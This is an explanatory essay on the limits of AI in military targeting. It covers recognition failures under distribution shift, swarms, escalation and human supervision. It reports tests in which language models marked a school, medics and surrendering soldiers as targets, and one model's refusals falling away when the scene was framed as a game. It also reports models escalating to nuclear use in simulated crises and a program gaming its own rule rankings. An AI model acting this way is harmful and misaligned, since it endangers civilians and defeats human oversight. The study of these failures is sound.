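The rates of 95% and 2%, which the example treats as constant, vary from place to place because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Ilachinski used the term "scaling" problem for the broader difficulty that engineers develop and test a system in static, orderly surroundings, but it then has to perform in changing, disorderly ones.

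Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested target recognition on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its standard test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network identified the right type of vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

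It could do so because the ground around the vehicles was much the same in the training and test images. Other researchers had pointed this out in 2004, but the benchmark stayed in use. Ilachinski had warned that a network may learn hidden patterns in its training data instead of the ones its builders intended, and this is an example.

Shaya also used a newer set of images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. A network trained on the two plainest settings, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on held-out images from those settings and 22.8% on images from the other three, a factory, a town and woodland. Hiding most of the background raised the score on those three to 30.8%, so the background explains only a small part of the drop.

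Accuracy falls similarly when the viewing angle changes. Networks trained on images from a single angle got 83% to 89% of images right at that angle. Across all of Shaya's training mixes, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help.

The most worrying result for a military is that the network was worse at recognising a vehicle when its training images showed most other vehicles from the test angle but not that one. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4% when the network had no training images of any vehicle at the test angle. When it had them for all but a few vehicles, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mostly labelled them as vehicles it had seen from that angle. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every side but may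 have only a handful of pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, so its image collection is likely to have such gaps.

These tests used civilian vehicles and deliberately hard changes of scene, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to a fielded system either. Pretraining on more radar images may not stop a network from relying on the background. Shaya tried a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, and it relied on the background even more.

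### Scarce and unrepresentative data

One remedy for distribution shift is to train on images from everywhere a force might fight. In 2014, a leading image-recognition contest used 1.2 million hand-labelled training images in 1,000 categories. Ilachinski thought it would be an "enormous undertaking" for the Pentagon to build a similar dataset for its own environments, which look very different from the photographs on the internet.

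Developers of driverless cars can send out more cars when they need more data, but weapons developers cannot collect data on an enemy's air-defence sites this way. Transformer notes that Waymo collected data from millions of miles of driving and still operates only in limited, carefully mapped places. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, adds that the vast majority of self-driving development and deployment has taken place in San Francisco.

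Researchers collect images of the vehicles they can get hold of. The Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks appear in the MSTAR dataset from the 1990s and in a European image collection used in a 2026 test. Many T-72s are still in service, but such collections are a poor guide to an enemy's newest vehicles.

Developers can also generate artificial images of a missile launcher from any angle and in any weather. This fills gaps in the training data cheaply, but they first have to know what the launcher looks like, and the artificial images may differ from real ones in ways that cause another distribution shift.

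### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial images

An enemy will also create distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage hides the features that a classifier relies on, so the classifier misses more targets. Decoys imitate those features. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a 2020 exercise in which American soldiers and marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. This counted as a success in the exercise, but in a war it would have meant that the enemy's decoy had worked.

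Decoys are especially difficult because a higher threshold does little to exclude them. The strict setting above produces 80 true and 20 false alarms. If 50 of the other objects are decoys good enough for the classifier to flag 80% of them, as it does real targets, they add 40 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 80% to about 57%.

Adversarial images, which are designed to fool a network, are another kind of deception. Ilachinski describes an experiment in which a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. Ilachinski calls the pattern random, but the researchers had calculated it to fool the network. Other researchers produced images that looked like static but that a network labelled as a lion or some other object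 with 99.99% confidence. The same images often fool networks with different designs or training data, so Ilachinski concluded that every network of this kind has such "blind spots". He expected armed forces to suffer from them and to exploit them in an opponent's weapons.

These experiments altered image files directly. An enemy who can't get into the weapon's computer has to alter the object itself, in a way that works from different distances and angles. The worry is reasonable, but camouflage nets and inflatable decoy tanks are probably a more common problem for now.

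### Confidently wrong

Misidentification is harder to manage because a classifier's confidence scores may stay high when it is given images unlike those it was trained on. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to recognise a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. Testers then used it to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

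In this case, a threshold of 0.8 would have let most of the errors through. A confidence score is only useful as a probability if somebody has checked it against results, for example by confirming that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 are missiles, and a check in one setting may not hold in another.

A force can't reliably detect a drop in a recognition system's performance by averaging its confidence scores in the field. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses mathematically why this method tends to overestimate a radar detector's performance under distribution shift. The Defense Science Board (2016) asked for systems that let people readily determine whether the systems are working within their "envelope of competence", which a classifier's own confidence score doesn't do.

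### Cummings's four kinds of reasoning

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, proposed a more general way to predict what machines would do badly. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, extended a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. It has four kinds of behaviour, in order of how much uncertainty they have to deal with:

- Skills are fast, practised responses, such as adjusting an aircraft's controls to keep it on course.
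- Rules are stored procedures, such as the checklist a pilot follows when a fire light comes on.
- Knowledge is for situations that no rule quite fits. In 2009, an airline captain who had lost both engines had to imagine how each option would turn out, and landed on the Hudson River.
- Expertise adds judgement and intuition, and is most valuable when there is little time and a lot of uncertainty.

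Cummings argued that skills were the easiest to automate, provided the sensors were good enough, and that many rules could be automated too, but that knowledge and expertise were beyond computers. A drone could therefore hit a fixed target on a military base, as many missiles already did, but it couldn't determine from live video that it had found a specific person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She thought letting a drone decide whether a specific target met the criteria for attack was "still several years away".

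She argued that computer vision had far to go, citing programs that were 60% to 70% accurate with 1,000 categories of object and 15.8% accurate with about 22,000. In the same month, Ilachinski cited newer networks and listed image recognition among the tasks in which AI had already overtaken people. Her objection was that such programs are brittle even in slightly unfamiliar situations, which a good benchmark result wouldn't disprove.

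Her framework is useful mainly because it focuses on uncertainty. It is less useful as a ranking of tasks, since the same task can rank higher or lower depending on the conditions. Labelling a tank in an open desert is close to following a rule, but labelling one that is half hidden in a wood and surrounded by decoys may take expertise.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few accuracy figures for military recognition systems are public, and they are often hard to interpret. An early example is from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the programme's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials in the Middle East. Without the base rate and the number of false alarms, that figure doesn't show how far an analyst could rely on an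 alert.

A European test is much better documented. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 military videos. The detectors can't have been trained on the videos, because only members of the research consortium had them. Drones filmed some in France, and ground-level cameras filmed the rest in Norway, partly in snow. The test used only two labels, "person" and "vehicle".

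The researchers measured average precision. To calculate it, a tester gradually lowers the detector's confidence threshold and records, at each step, the share of objects it has found and the share of its alarms that are correct. Average precision summarises the curve of these two shares in one number, with 100% as a perfect score. In the main comparison, an alarm counted as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

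The best detector scored 29.3%. On a measure that requires closer overlap, none reached 10% for small objects (less than about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. All the unmodified detectors scored at least 58% on large images of people. Extra training on civilian drone pictures raised one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% for views from the air, but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% for views from the ground.

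The best detector's 29% score depends partly on how accurately it drew boxes around objects, so it isn't the share of objects it found. Some of the lost marks were for harmless errors, such as finding a tank but leaving the gun barrel out of the box. More importantly, none of the detectors had trained on military images. The test therefore shows, as Liezenga and colleagues conclude, that free civilian software is a poor substitute for military data, but it did not measure how well purpose-built systems perform.

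The US Army is developing aided target recognition software for drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the Army trains the software on images of targets from many environments, has tried it with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. The article gives no error rates.

In January 2026, a small drone over a snowy Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the mission's limits and that a standby pilot didn't have to intervene. The "several years" Cummings gave had evidently passed, at least for one vehicle on a range. One success isn't enough to estimate an error rate, though, and the vehicle's crew wasn't trying to hide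 it.

The limitation that has eased most since 2017 is the need to train a separate network for every kind of object. General-purpose AI models can now describe objects they weren't specifically trained to find, and can give reasons. In the simulations in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was given a picture of a civilian camera drone and advised against intercepting it, while a cheaper model classified the same drone as an approaching threat. Three small models in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) each misidentified at least one civilian drone. These are only a few published examples, but they suggest that larger models are better at this, and larger models are harder to run on a small drone.

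General models may also reduce the work of labelling. According to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, the American AI evaluation company Vals considers it a more immediate risk that people will use these models to label large amounts of combat video and then train targeting systems on the results. Any systematic mistake in the labels would carry over into the weapons.

### Recognising an object and judging its status

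Even if a program recognised every object correctly, that wouldn't be enough to determine which ones a force may attack. Applying the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants depends on status, which includes what a person is doing and what a building is for. A soldier who has surrendered may still wear the same uniform, and a truck looks the same from above whether it is carrying shells or flour.

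As a rule of thumb, Ilachinski thought the AI of 2017 could probably automate a task if a person could do it within seconds. A person can recognise a tank at a glance, but an analyst may need hours with maps, records and old photographs to establish that a building is now a school. The analyst has to combine several indirect clues into the most likely explanation. This is called abductive reasoning, and Ilachinski judged computers to be far behind people at it.

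On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Reports of the number of children killed range from more than 100 to at least 165. The school was next to a military compound, though a wall had separated them for years. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's computer systems didn't share information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* relays reports that an internal US inquiry blamed outdated data and denied that the technology had caused the misidentification, but Bloomberg reported that excessive reliance on the Maven targeting system had played a part. In either case, the building was easy to see, but its use was misidentified.

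Up-to-date pictures may not be enough to prevent such a mistake. Vals showed AI models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025, one showing children in a playground, and asked for military targets. Albeu's Albanian account of the study, *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of the standard runs. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that this was the highest rate of any model.

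Vals also tested 14 models on drone footage and on about 200 simulated camera views of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Some repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded, or soldiers with their hands up as targets. These results don't give an error rate for a real weapon. The models were commercial products too slow to guide a drone in real time. In some runs, the researchers asked only whether people were visible, and a model that correctly answers yes hasn't misidentified anyone, even if a simulated strike follows. The comparison between companies is also doubtful, because a model that refuses to mark targets makes no targeting errors. GPT-6 Astra's compliance rate rose from 6% to 92% when the researchers described the scene as a computer game.

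Recognition software could also protect civilians. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes systems that look for people passing through a target area, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they find any. False alarms are less serious here than in choosing targets because they usually only delay the attack, so a commander can set the detection threshold very low and accept hundreds of them. The main difficulty is that an enemy who learns of such a system can paint the same symbols on an ammunition truck.

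## Unexpected behaviour in complex systems and swarms

A weapon that recognised every object correctly could still do something its builders hadn't expected. The second of the four gaps Ilachinski finds is that the Pentagon underrates this problem, particularly for systems that operate in changing surroundings or alongside other autonomous systems. He doesn't expect the problem to disappear as the technology matures, and his October paper calls the unpredictability of autonomous systems "fundamental".

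### Parts that react to one another

His argument starts from complex adaptive systems, which consist of many parts that respond to one another and change as their surroundings change. Ant colonies, economies and road traffic are common examples. Each part acts on what it can detect nearby, and nothing directs the system as a whole. The parts' responses are often nonlinear, so a small disturbance may have no effect or a disproportionately large one.

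Complex systems and swarms produce emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that isn't built into any of its parts and can't be found by examining them separately. For example, when one driver brakes briefly on a busy motorway, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake harder, and the next one harder still, until cars some way back come to a stop. The jam then moves backwards along the road while the cars in it creep forwards.

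Ilachinski treats even a single uncrewed vehicle as a complex adaptive system. Its software has separate modules that estimate its position, map its surroundings, plan a route, steer and aim. If jamming shifts the position estimate by 30 metres, the map shifts too. Even if every module works as specified, the planner may then avoid a building that isn't there, and the detour may point the camera at a truck the targeting module would otherwise never have examined.

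A system that learns can also surprise its builders by ranking useless rules highly. EURISKO, a self-improving program from the early 1980s, invented rules of thumb and ranked them. One rule kept rising in the ranking although it was useless. The program's builder found that EURISKO had entered a name as the "creator" of an existing rule, and that this meaningless credit was raising the rank.

The comparison between autonomous weapons and complex adaptive systems is looser than Ilachinski suggests. Engineers usually fix a neural network's weights before a weapon goes into service, so the weapon responds to its surroundings without learning from them. Ilachinski thinks even a cursory look at a vehicle's interacting parts justifies the comparison, but it applies best to systems that learn in use and to groups of machines that react to each other.

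### A simple rule with no shortcut

To show that some behaviour is unpredictable in principle, Ilachinski uses a mathematical toy called a cellular automaton. It is a row of cells, each either on or off, that all update at once. In the version called rule 110, an "off" cell turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on. An "on" cell stays on unless both its neighbours are on. Starting from a single "on" cell (#), the first seven rows are:

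```
. . . . . . #
. . . . . # #
. . . . # # #
. . . # # . #
. . # # # # #
. # # . . . #
# # # . . # #
```

The pattern becomes much more intricate as it grows. Mathematicians have proved that, with the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Under the halting theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so none can determine for every starting row whether the pattern will eventually die out. In general, the only way to find out what the automaton will do is to run it.

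Ilachinski reasons that if a rule that fits in two sentences can have this property, knowing all of a weapon's internal rules won't generally be enough to predict what it will do.

The proof applies to a row that can grow without limit, as he admits in a footnote. A row of 600 cells has a finite number of patterns and must eventually repeat itself, so in principle someone could work out everything it will ever do. But there are $2^{600}$ patterns, about $4 \times 10^{180}$, which is far too many to check in practice. The theorem also rules out only a method that works in every case. Engineers can still prove particular facts about a particular system, and nobody has shown that a typical weapon's software is as hard to predict as rule 110.

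### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems people already operate, because small failures combine in ways that nobody anticipated.

Ilachinski's example is the crash of a DC-10 airliner at Chicago in 1979. An engine and its mounting tore away from the left wing. The damage caused the slats on the front edge of that wing to retract and disabled two warnings, for slats that no longer matched between the wings and for an approaching stall. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these failures. Together, the failures left the crew too little chance to recognise and prevent the stall.

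Perrow classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if failures follow sequences that people expect and can see, and complex if failures spread along paths nobody planned. (Ilachinski's explanation of "linear" also includes a different idea, that effects are proportional to their causes.) Coupling is tight if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that operators can't pause or improvise.

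| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Operators can isolate a failed part | Failures are predictable, but operators have little time to improvise |
| **Complex interactions** | Surprises occur, but operators have time to correct them | Surprises spread before anyone understands them |

A missile-defence battery working alone, with an operator who can veto a launch, is tightly coupled because the speed of the incoming missile determines how quickly the battery must respond. Its interactions are fairly linear, since the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it and the launcher fires. These interactions become more complex when the battery shares radar tracks with other batteries and friendly aircraft fly through the same airspace. A faulty identification signal from an aircraft could then combine with a wrong track from another battery.

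A swarm has complex interactions because each drone's movement depends on that of its neighbours. Its coupling is harder to classify, because drones flying close together have a fraction of a second to avoid a collision, which is tight coupling, but the swarm can lose several drones and keep operating, which is loose coupling.

That tolerance of losses depends on the drones failing independently. If a mission needs 40 working drones out of 50 and each has a 10% chance of breaking down, there is about a 99% chance that enough will work. An added 2% chance of a software fault that disables all of them at once lowers this to about 97%, and even with 500 drones for a mission that needs 400, it can't rise above 98%. According to Ilachinski, a shared fault occurred in 2007, when eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line.

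Ilachinski places autonomous weapons among systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow recommends that the people closest to a failure in such a system analyse it slowly and carefully, but tight coupling leaves them no time. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. An "inevitable" accident could occur once in ten missions or once in a million, and a commander would accept the second rate much more readily. Other researchers have studied organisations such as the crews of American aircraft carriers, which run dangerous, tightly coupled operations with relatively few accidents because they train and check constantly.

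### Three rules that produce a flock

A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate through local rules and communication instead of individual human control. The best-known rules come from Craig Reynolds, who programmed a flock of artificial birds in the 1980s. Each bird follows three rules:

- separation: keep a minimum distance from other birds and objects
- alignment: match the velocity of nearby birds
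- cohesion: move towards the centre of the nearby birds

One simple way to turn these rules into a program is to have each drone adjust its velocity $v_i$ several times a second:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + s\sum_j \frac{x_i - x_j}{|x_i - x_j|^2} + a\,(\bar v - v_i) + c\,(\bar x - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the drone's position, the $x_j$ are its neighbours' positions, and $\bar v$ and $\bar x$ are the neighbours' average velocity and position. The numbers $s$, $a$ and $c$ set the strength of separation, alignment and cohesion.

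Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second behind two others, which are 20 and 40 metres ahead and flying at 12 metres a second. With $s = 8$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$, separation slows the drone by 0.6 metres a second, cohesion speeds it up by 0.6, and alignment adds 1, so its new speed is 11. If the nearer drone were only 5 metres ahead, separation would slow it by 1.8, cohesion would add only 0.45, and alignment would still add 1, so it would brake to 9.65 even though its neighbours were flying faster.

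When a flock of drones meets a tower, the leading drones swerve left or right to avoid it, and their neighbours align with them, so the flock splits. Beyond the tower, cohesion pulls the two halves back together, but only if they can still detect each other. If each drone detects neighbours up to 50 metres away and the halves are 80 metres apart, they become two flocks and may never rejoin.

None of the three rules includes an instruction to split. Whether the flock splits depends on the width of the tower, the speed of the flock, the detection range and how the drones were arranged when they arrived. The programmer can know every rule exactly and still have to run a simulation to find out.

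### Working back from the behaviour to the rules

A military may know what it wants a swarm to do, such as search a valley without leaving gaps, but it also needs rules for each drone that will make the group do it. Ilachinski reported that, as of November 2016, no general method existed for deriving such rules.

Designers can simulate a swarm's rules to see what group behaviour they produce, but they have no direct way to derive the rules from a desired behaviour. They have to guess some rules, simulate them, look at the result and guess again. Different rules can also produce much the same group behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't identify a single correct set.

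The search grows quickly. Three rules, each with ten possible strengths and ten possible detection ranges, give a million combinations. At one minute per simulation, one computer would take almost two years to try them all, and that would cover only one landscape and one starting arrangement.

Designers can automate the search for rules. In evolutionary methods, a computer keeps the rule sets that perform best, combines and alters them, and tests the results, but it may never find a good set. In reinforcement learning, the drones receive a reward when the group does well, but dividing that reward among them is difficult. If 30 drones search a valley and one finds a launcher, the program has to work out how much the other 29 contributed by ruling out other places.

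Both methods select behaviour that did well in simulations. They don't show what the drones will do in a landscape the designers didn't simulate, or when a real radio drops half its messages.

### Steering a swarm

Ilachinski describes how an operator's workload grows with the number of robots, $n$. If an operator has to direct each robot separately, the work grows in proportion to $n$. At 20 seconds per drone, one round of instructions for 30 drones takes ten minutes. If each drone's task depends on what the others are doing, the work can grow faster than $n$, because any two drones might get in each other's way and 30 drones form 435 pairs. In one experiment, operators coordinating box-pushing robots soon had almost no time left for anything else.

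For a large swarm, the commander therefore needs commands that take the same effort however many drones there are. Ilachinski describes four approaches:

| Approach | What the commander does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Switches the swarm between built-in behaviours, such as loiter or rally | The effect on the whole group is uncertain |
| Policies | Sets goals and limits, and leaves the drones to choose their actions | The wording must be precise enough for software and simple enough for a person |
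| Playbook | Calls a prepared plan, as in American football | The plan may not fit the situation |
| Proxy | Gives orders to software that passes them on to the drones | The commander depends on the software's translation |

The commander can also steer the swarm by controlling a few of its drones. A controlled drone can act as a leader that the others follow, or as a "predator" that they avoid, which is useful for splitting a group. The others can also treat the controlled drones as ordinary neighbours, whose movements gradually pull the swarm in the intended direction.

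The timing of a command matters as much as its content. An order to turn may work well when the flock is together but divide it permanently if it arrives while the flock is passing a tower. The commander may do better to wait, but has to know where the drones are to judge when to act, and jamming or a slow link can make that information out of date. In a study of a foraging swarm, longer delays made performance worse, although operators did better if they could predict the swarm's movements.

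### What swarms have done

Ilachinski had real examples to draw on. In 2014, Harvard researchers showed robots building towers and pyramids from foam bricks without a central controller. Each robot responded to the bricks others had already laid. That year, Harvard researchers also got a thousand tiny robots to assemble themselves into preset shapes.

Outdoor flight was harder. A Hungarian team that flew a decentralised flock of drones in 2014 had to cope with drifting satellite position readings, slow reactions and unreliable radio. In 2018, the team flew 30 drones in a confined space, using evolutionary methods to tune the flocking rules. In a military test over California in October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones, which flew in formation and adjusted when individual drones dropped out.

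The best-documented use in combat is much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used as many as eight. After people choose the target area, the drones coordinate among themselves, including on when to strike. By Ilachinski's rough threshold of more than ten robots, these groups would be too small to count as swarms. Light shows with thousands of drones don't count either, because each drone follows a preplanned route.

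These examples show that engineers can get useful group behaviour from local rules. They provide much less evidence about how a large armed swarm would behave while an enemy was jamming it and shooting at it.

### When opposing systems react to each other

Engineers can simulate their own swarm but usually can't examine the enemy's software, and the two systems may react to each other faster than officers on either side can follow.

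Ilachinski's closest precedent is a financial crash on 6 May 2010. A large investor's program began selling futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales helped to raise the volume. Few buyers were available, prices fell, and the fall spread to the wider stock market, although no programmer had intended to cause a crash.

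A simple model shows how two weapons systems could get into a similar loop. Suppose Blue's system answers each Red action with 1.5 times the force, and Red's system answers each Blue action with 0.6 times the force. Each full exchange multiplies the force by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the confrontation dies down. If Red raises its multiplier from 0.6 to 0.7, each exchange multiplies the force by 1.05. After 100 exchanges, which take less than two minutes at one per second, the force is about 130 times its starting level.

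Blue hasn't changed anything, and its engineers could test their own system for years without finding the problem, because it comes from the product of the two settings. The growth wouldn't be this smooth in practice, since real forces run out of weapons and respond in steps, such as warning, jamming and firing. Still, the two sides could each buy a system that seemed safe, and the combination could be dangerous.

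In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND reported on a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. An opponent may have trouble reading this signal, because a change in software is much harder to see than a fleet leaving port.

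RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, software may treat a ship holding its fire only as an opportunity to attack, when a human officer may recognise an offer to stop. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more wargames, which can reveal how a crisis could escalate but not how likely that is.

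### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a model run each of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete.

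More recent results disagree about how readily models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, contrast their own games with simulations by Kenneth Payne, in which models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a crisis. They ran three versions, a few times each:

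| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| The players set their own goals | The crisis stopped short of war, with nuclear demonstrations but no attacks |
| One country, Red, also received new tactical nuclear weapons | The players again avoided escalation, this time without demonstrations |
| Red had to settle the dispute on its own terms | The players used nuclear weapons |

There were very few games, but they cast doubt on 95% as a general rate. At that rate, the chance of even two games in a row without nuclear use would be about 1 in 400.

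The results don't show what caused the difference. League and Dawson suspect it was the goals, but their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that the text used to train the models contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, to compare set goals with free ones, and moves chosen from a menu with moves the players write themselves.

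CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similarly controlled experiment with human players. In early 2023, people with at least ten years of national security experience played through simulated crises in a randomised trial that varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI.

Even a well-controlled result might not predict what a model would do in a real crisis. In a set of Napoleonic games, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board, apparently because the model was reproducing history rather than responding to the game. Running the same model a thousand times would measure such a bias precisely but would not correct it. There is also no record of a nuclear exchange to check the results against. The models in these games play the role of whole governments, whereas a real staff would more likely ask a model for advice and could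 ignore it.

### How far limits make behaviour predictable

A good reply to Ilachinski's broader claim is that a commander only has to rule out the worst outcomes, not predict everything a weapon will do. Even rule 110 has firm limits. Its pattern can spread by at most one cell per step, so we can tell without running the automaton that a cell 700 places from the only cell that starts "on" will still be off after 600 steps.

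The same reasoning applies to weapons. In still air, a drone that flies at 20 metres a second and has a ten-minute battery can't get more than 12 kilometres from its launch point, whatever its software does. A mechanical lock can stop its warhead from arming until a person releases the lock. These limits hold even if nobody can predict the drone's route, so the Pentagon's requirement to limit engagements in time and area is a sensible response to unpredictability. Ilachinski himself accepts that people can understand the general kinds of behaviour a complex system produces even if they can't predict each instance.

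However, limits do not prevent errors within the bounds they set. A circle with a radius of 12 kilometres contains about 450 square kilometres, and the drone may still choose the wrong truck anywhere inside it. Cutting the flight to one minute reduces the area to about 4.5 square kilometres, which people could check much more thoroughly before launch, but leaves the drone hardly any time to search for a target. Some limits depend on the systems they are meant to restrict. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may cross a boundary without detecting it, while a simple timer would still work.

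Ilachinski's claim is therefore too strong for a weapon with a short mission, a small area and software that doesn't learn in use. The claim is much more convincing for a large swarm that searches for hours among civilians, because limits loose enough for the swarm to do its job also allow serious surprises.

Limits on when and where a weapon can operate also don't restrict how an opponent responds to it. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices to stabilise and begin to recover, and regulators later introduced pauses for individual stocks. An exchange can stop every trader at once, but no one has that authority over two opposing armies. Each can only restrain its own machines, for instance by allowing them to return fire a fixed number of times before a person has to approve more. This would prevent an exchange of fire from continuing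 indefinitely without human approval, even if the enemy's settings were unknown. But it would also give an enemy who discovered the limit a reason to fire one more salvo than the system could answer without approval.

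## Human supervision of targeting

A rule that hands a decision back to a person, such as a limit on automatic return fire, only helps if that person is able to make the decision. Suppose software identifies a truck beside a wood as a missile launcher and proposes an attack to an officer. She is a real check on the software only if:

- she understands the proposal, including what evidence it rests on and what will happen if she approves it
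- she has information about the truck that doesn't come from the software
- she has time to use that information
- she can refuse, and nothing happens to the truck unless she agrees.

The need to give supervisors information independent of the software's is easy to neglect. Suppose an officer must approve every attack, and 5% of the software's proposals are wrong. If she has video from a second drone and misses one in ten of those errors, 0.5% of all proposals are both wrong and approved. If she sees only the picture that misled the software, she might miss eight in ten, and the figure rises to 4%.

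An officer can also have formal authority to refuse a target but little practical freedom to use it. If she has to justify each refusal in writing but not each approval, she has a reason to approve, especially if her commander judges the staff by how many targets it produces.

Of the conditions for proper supervision, time is the easiest to calculate. If the software proposes 60 trucks an hour as targets and a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can check 12 of them. Checking them all would take five officers. One officer working alone would end an eight-hour shift with 384 unchecked proposals, which would take another 32 hours to check, and many of the trucks would have driven off by then. She could instead spend one minute on each proposal, or check only the 12 most doubtful each hour, but the software's confidence scores are a poor guide to which those are.

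### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots use a similar calculation for vehicles. They call the number that one operator can manage the "fan-out". It depends on the neglect time, $N$, for which a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, $I$, that the operator needs to set it going again:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

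If each vehicle can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is $10/2 + 1 = 6$. While the first vehicle runs alone, the operator can spend 2 minutes on each of five others before the first needs attention again.

Six is an upper limit, because it assumes that the vehicles need her attention one at a time and that she never pauses. If she takes an extra 30 seconds to remember what each vehicle was doing, the fan-out falls to five. If jamming cuts the neglect time to four minutes, the fan-out falls to three, so she can no longer supervise half the vehicles just when the mission becomes difficult.

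The formula also covers only the work of keeping the vehicles going. If each of the six vehicles proposes two targets an hour, checking those 12 proposals properly would take the operator the whole hour, leaving no time for steering.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

An officer has to rely on the software for whatever she can't check herself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher on her own screen. In an error of commission, she follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's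 advice even when it is sound.

Calibrated trust lies between the two. It means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. An officer might reasonably accept most of a program's identifications in open desert but check every one the same program makes in a town.

This is easier to define than to achieve, and Ilachinski includes it in his third gap, the missing framework for autonomy. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study had warned that militaries would misuse autonomous systems if people trusted them too much or too little. But Ilachinski complains that the Board gave only a "tepid" definition of trust and little guidance on how to apply it. It did name six barriers to trust:

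- The machine senses and reasons about its surroundings differently from a person.
- It may not detect that its surroundings, or its own condition, have changed.
- People may be unable to predict it or redirect it.
- It may pursue a different goal from its operator's. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the pilots were trying to land while the flight computer was trying to climb away for another attempt.
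- Slow interfaces, such as pointing and clicking, get in the way of working together.
- If it learns in use, the trust it earned earlier may no longer be justified.

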